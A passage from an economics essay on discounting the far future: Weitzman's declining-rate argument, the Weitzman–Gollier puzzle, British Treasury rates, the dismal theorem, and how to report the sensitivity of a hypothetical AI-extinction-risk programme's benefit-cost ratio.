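With steady welfare, dividing the lower limit by ten adds only about 46 years to the average, so the infinite average matters little in practice. The limit would have to be about 10^-23 a year for the average to reach 1,000 years. With growth and a curvature of utility (θ) of 1, V contains a term in 1/d², where d is the net rate. Dividing the limit by ten then multiplies most of the total by ten, so the total depends almost entirely on a number nobody can estimate.

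### Weitzman's argument for the lowest rate

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) applied this reasoning to the return on capital. Nobody knows what investments will earn in the distant future, so he gave each possible rate a probability. He then averaged the discount factors (what a later dollar is worth today at each rate) instead of the rates themselves. The table shows this calculation for $1,000 when the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever.

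| Years ahead | Worth today at 1% | Worth today at 5% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $607 | $756 | 2.8% |
| 50 | $607 | $82 | $344 | 2.1% |
| 100 | $368 | $7 | $187 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135 | $0.05 | $68 | 1.3% |
| 500 | $6.74 | almost nothing | $3.37 | 1.1% |

Discounting at the average rate of 3% would make the $1,000 worth $50 after a century, about a quarter of the correct average. The single rate that gives the correct average falls towards 1% over time, because the 5% case soon contributes almost nothing. After that, being unsure whether the rate is 1% only halves the expected value compared with being certain of it, however distant the benefit.

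If the two rates are yearly chances of extinction, the falling rate also reflects what survivors would learn. People who had survived a century would have good evidence that the risk was low, and should raise their probability for the 1% rate from 50% to 98%.

The argument works only if the uncertainty is persistent. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, with equal chances of 1% and 5%, high and low rates would mostly cancel and the right discount rate would stay at 2.98% for ever. Weitzman adds that if low rates last a long time but not for ever, his result holds for distant centuries but not for still more distant millennia. He also assumes a small project whose payoff is unrelated to how rich the world turns out to be.

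His argument also doesn't remove discounting in the nearer term. If the rate is known to be 3% for the first century, a benefit after that loses 95% of its value before uncertainty about later rates begins to lower the effective discount rate.

Newell and Pizer's *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of American interest rates to estimate how far discount rates should fall in practice. It used one model in which rates wander freely and another in which they return to an average. The data could not show which model was right, although the choice matters a great deal after a few centuries.

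### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier noticed that a similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a project costs $1 today and pays $10 in 100 years, and the return on capital is again equally likely to be 1% or 5%.

- **Averaging present values.** The $10 is worth $1.87 today, so the project passes.
- **Averaging future values.** The $1 would otherwise grow to $2.72 at 1% or $148 at 5%, which averages $75.57. The project pays only $10, so it fails.

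The second method implies a discount rate of 4.3% over the century, rising towards 5% as the horizon lengthens. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) argue that the two methods conflict because both leave out how much an extra dollar matters to the people who receive it.

In their model, people choose their consumption to suit the return on capital. If θ is 1, they consume the same amount today in either case, and consumption then grows at the return minus ρ. After 100 years, people in the 5% world are 55 times richer than people in the 1% world, so an extra dollar does them 1/55 as much good. The project costs the richer people $138, which hurts them about as much as losing $2.50 would hurt the poorer people, who instead gain $7.28. The project is therefore worth doing, which is also the conclusion from the present-value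 method.

At other values of θ, today's consumption also depends on the return, and neither simple average is exactly right. When Gollier and Weitzman weight each case by the value of an extra dollar, the two methods agree on a single rate that declines towards the lowest possible one. Freeman (2010), in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, shows that the future-value method can reject projects that would raise expected welfare. Most economists who work on the question accept a declining rate but disagree about the conditions it requires.

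The puzzle concerns only the return on capital. An uncertain hazard rate does not create it, because the chance that anyone is alive in 2500 is the average of the chances under each hypothesis.

### Official discount rates

Britain adopted declining discount rates in 2003, and France followed. HM Treasury's guidance, *Discounting* (February 2026), sets 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Since 2018, calculations have stopped at year 125. Effects on health and life have their own rates of 1.5%, 1.29% and 1.07% over the same periods, because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials must repeat the calculation without pure time preference, using rates that fall to 0.86% after year 300.

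In June 2026, an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), recommended rates of 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the three periods. Using British consumption data since 1830, Freeman and Groom found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to justify much decline in the rate over time. Only the possibility of a lasting change in growth justified a larger decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over a century, with little further fall. The Treasury then said it would cut the main rate to 3%, according to the news site WDEZ, and promised full details with the October budget.

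For projects that protect society against disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, Freeman and Groom recommend discount rates of 1.5%, 1% and 0.75%. These projects bring the largest benefits when people are poorest and need them most. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe might qualify, although the catastrophe could also happen during a boom.

The next table applies the British rates to the $1 billion programme, counting benefits for 125 years. The two proposed schedules have no special rate for health. Freeman and Groom would instead raise the money value of a healthy year over time, and suggest 2% a year as an acceptable default.

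| Rates | V, in present years | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 health rates | 60 | 0.6 |
| Proposed standard rates, with health values rising 2% a year | 84 | 0.8 |
| Proposed disaster-protection rates, with health values rising 2% a year | about 220 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the value of a healthy year grows faster than the discount rate, so each year counts for more than the one before. The total is finite only because the count stops at year 125. Freeman and Groom recommend a full analysis of welfare beyond that date, since small changes in assumptions have huge effects there.

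In *Declining Discount Rates* (2014), Cropper, Freeman and colleagues asked whether the United States should follow Britain and France in replacing constant discount rates with declining ones. The White House's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, tells agencies to use 3% and 7%, and allows a lower positive rate as an extra test when a rule affects later generations. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2% and lower rates for the far future. President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn in January 2025, which restored the 2003 rates. At a constant 3%, with the value of a year of life held fixed, the programme's ratio is 0.33.

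### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's best-known result on uncertainty, the "dismal theorem" of 2009, concerns the size of the loss. If θ is 3, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1,000 times as much to people who are ten times poorer. Suppose each further tenfold fall in living standards is 10,000 times less likely than the last. Each fall then adds a tenth as much to the expected value of an extra unit as the one before, and the total is finite. If each is only 100 times less likely, it adds ten times as much, and the total is infinite. When probabilities shrink this slowly (a "fat tail"), people should be willing to give up almost everything today for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption later.

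Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if people are extremely averse to very low consumption, the tail is fat enough, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. The first condition alone implies that people should behave in a way nobody does. Under the standard formula with θ above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so people should spend any amount to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it.

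Weitzman has a good argument against relying on learning how bad climate change will be in time to respond. About a fifth of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air in 1,000 years, so people could find out only after it was too late to prevent the warming. Whether the argument also applies to AI depends on whether early failures would be small enough to learn from.

Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, considers uncertain discounting, but first shows how much depends on whether money can make up for the harm. With 2% growth, a θ of 2 and no pure time preference, avoiding 4°C of warming in 150 years is worth 0.4% of present consumption if the damage shrinks as people get richer, and 7.5% if it does not. Extinction is a harm that does not shrink this way.

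He then supposes that the probability distribution of warming has a fat tail, and that ρ might be very close to zero. The probability density of ρ is zero at ρ = 0 and rises steadily from there. He concludes that the total expected harm over all time is infinite.

Weitzman's conclusion that the expected loss is infinite doesn't follow from these assumptions. Warming takes time to build up, so the expected harm in year t grows only with the logarithm of t. The average discount factor shrinks in proportion to 1/t², which is fast enough to keep the total finite. Weitzman's proof shows that the harm becomes infinite at one extreme combination of values, but the average can still be finite if nearby combinations are unlikely enough. A little more probability at the extremes would make the total infinite. For example, this would happen if the density of ρ were above zero at zero, because the average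 discount factor would then shrink only in proportion to 1/t. Whether the loss is infinite therefore depends on the exact shape of a probability distribution at extreme values, where nobody has any evidence.

Weitzman calls the model "reverse engineered" and says the infinity stands for an "uncomfortably big number". According to Pannell Discussions' *Weitzman discounting* (2019), he thought fat tails should make economists more modest about cost-benefit analysis of climate change.

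Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) say in *Policymaking for Posterity* that even human extinction should not be given an infinite negative value. Jones's formula also gives any single lost year a finite value, so in the AI case only the sum over all years can become infinite.

### Ways to respond, and what they cost

The simplest response is to accept the average. In the three-rate example, the $1 billion programme then passes with a ratio of 1.6. But it would fail if the probability of the 0.01% rate were below 0.4% instead of 1%, and few people can tell such small probabilities apart. If the lowest rate were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the ratio would rise to 10.6.

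Capping the value of the future prevents such jumps. With a cap of 1,000 present years, the ratio falls to 0.69. The programme passes only if the cap is above 4,100, so the result depends on the choice of cap. Weitzman objects to caps on temperature or the time horizon for the same reason.

A ceiling on welfare per person stops growth from making the total infinite, and bounding utility this way sounds less arbitrary. But the three-rate example already assumes steady welfare, and its average is still 159. Limiting the total would require a ceiling on the value of the whole future, however many people it contains. Near that ceiling, a future ten times as long would be hardly any better, which is difficult to justify to the extra people.

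Some people would ignore very small probabilities. The 1% chance of a low rate is probably too large to ignore, but the programme's chance of preventing extinction is only one in ten million. Someone who ignored every probability below one in a million would reject the programme at every discount rate. They would also reject each of 10,000 similar programmes, even if together these cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Weitzman argues that a small probability is negligible only if the probability multiplied by the loss is also small.

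A final option applies when the disagreement is about ethics. If the three rates represent three views about ρ, someone unsure which is right could divide a budget between them in proportion to their credence in each, without calculating a combined total. The programme would not be worth funding at a 5% rate and would break even at 1%, but the 1% of the budget assigned to the 0.01% rate would go to it. This prevents one unlikely view from determining how the whole budget is spent. But it can waste money, because that view's share stays at 1% even if a particular decision matters 100 times more under it.

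Averaging across moral views requires a common unit of value, and there is no basis in the views themselves for choosing one. The programme's ratio is 1.6 if all three views give the present year the same value, but 0.33 if they give the whole future the same value, which is the same ratio as averaging the rates gives. This problem doesn't arise with uncertain hazards, because a year of life is worth the same whichever hazard turns out to be right.

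### What a sensitivity analysis should report

For long projects, the Treasury's February guidance requires a second calculation without pure time preference. Freeman and Groom would abolish this second calculation because they think the government should have one best estimate of social welfare. They would publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately. The invented programme's undiscounted benefits are $10 million a year for as long as humanity would otherwise survive, so it takes 100 years to recover the cost.

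That suits a government with an agreed rate. Private funders of AI safety have none, so they need to see how the answer changes as the rate varies. Muñoz Morán computes results for many combinations of risk and growth and leaves readers to supply their own credences.

A useful report would start with the break-even net rate, the highest rate at which the programme's expected benefits still cover its cost. For the $1 billion programme it is 1%, or 3% if a year of life is worth three times yearly output per person. If the same money cut the risk by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the break-even rate would be 100%, far above any rate an economist has proposed. Readers can then compare the break-even rate with their own beliefs without first agreeing on a single value.

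The report should also give the share of the benefit that comes after a stated date, and the result if only people alive today count. The last column below assumes that those people will live another 40 years.

| Net rate | Benefit-cost ratio | Share of benefit after 100 years | Share after 1,000 years | Ratio counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.7% | almost none | 0.17 |
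| 1% | 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | 37% | 0.39 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% | 90% | 0.40 |
| The three-rate average | 1.6 | 74% | 57% | 0.25 |

A ratio of 1.6 is misleading by itself because, as the last row shows, more than half of the benefit goes to people living over 1,000 years from now. Without them the ratio is 0.69. A funder who doubts that anyone can predict effects so far ahead should treat the programme as failing, even though its average ratio is above 1.

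The break-even cut in risk is also worth reporting. On the three-rate average, $1 billion must lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 16 million to break even. If only people alive today count, the minimum is one in 2.5 million.
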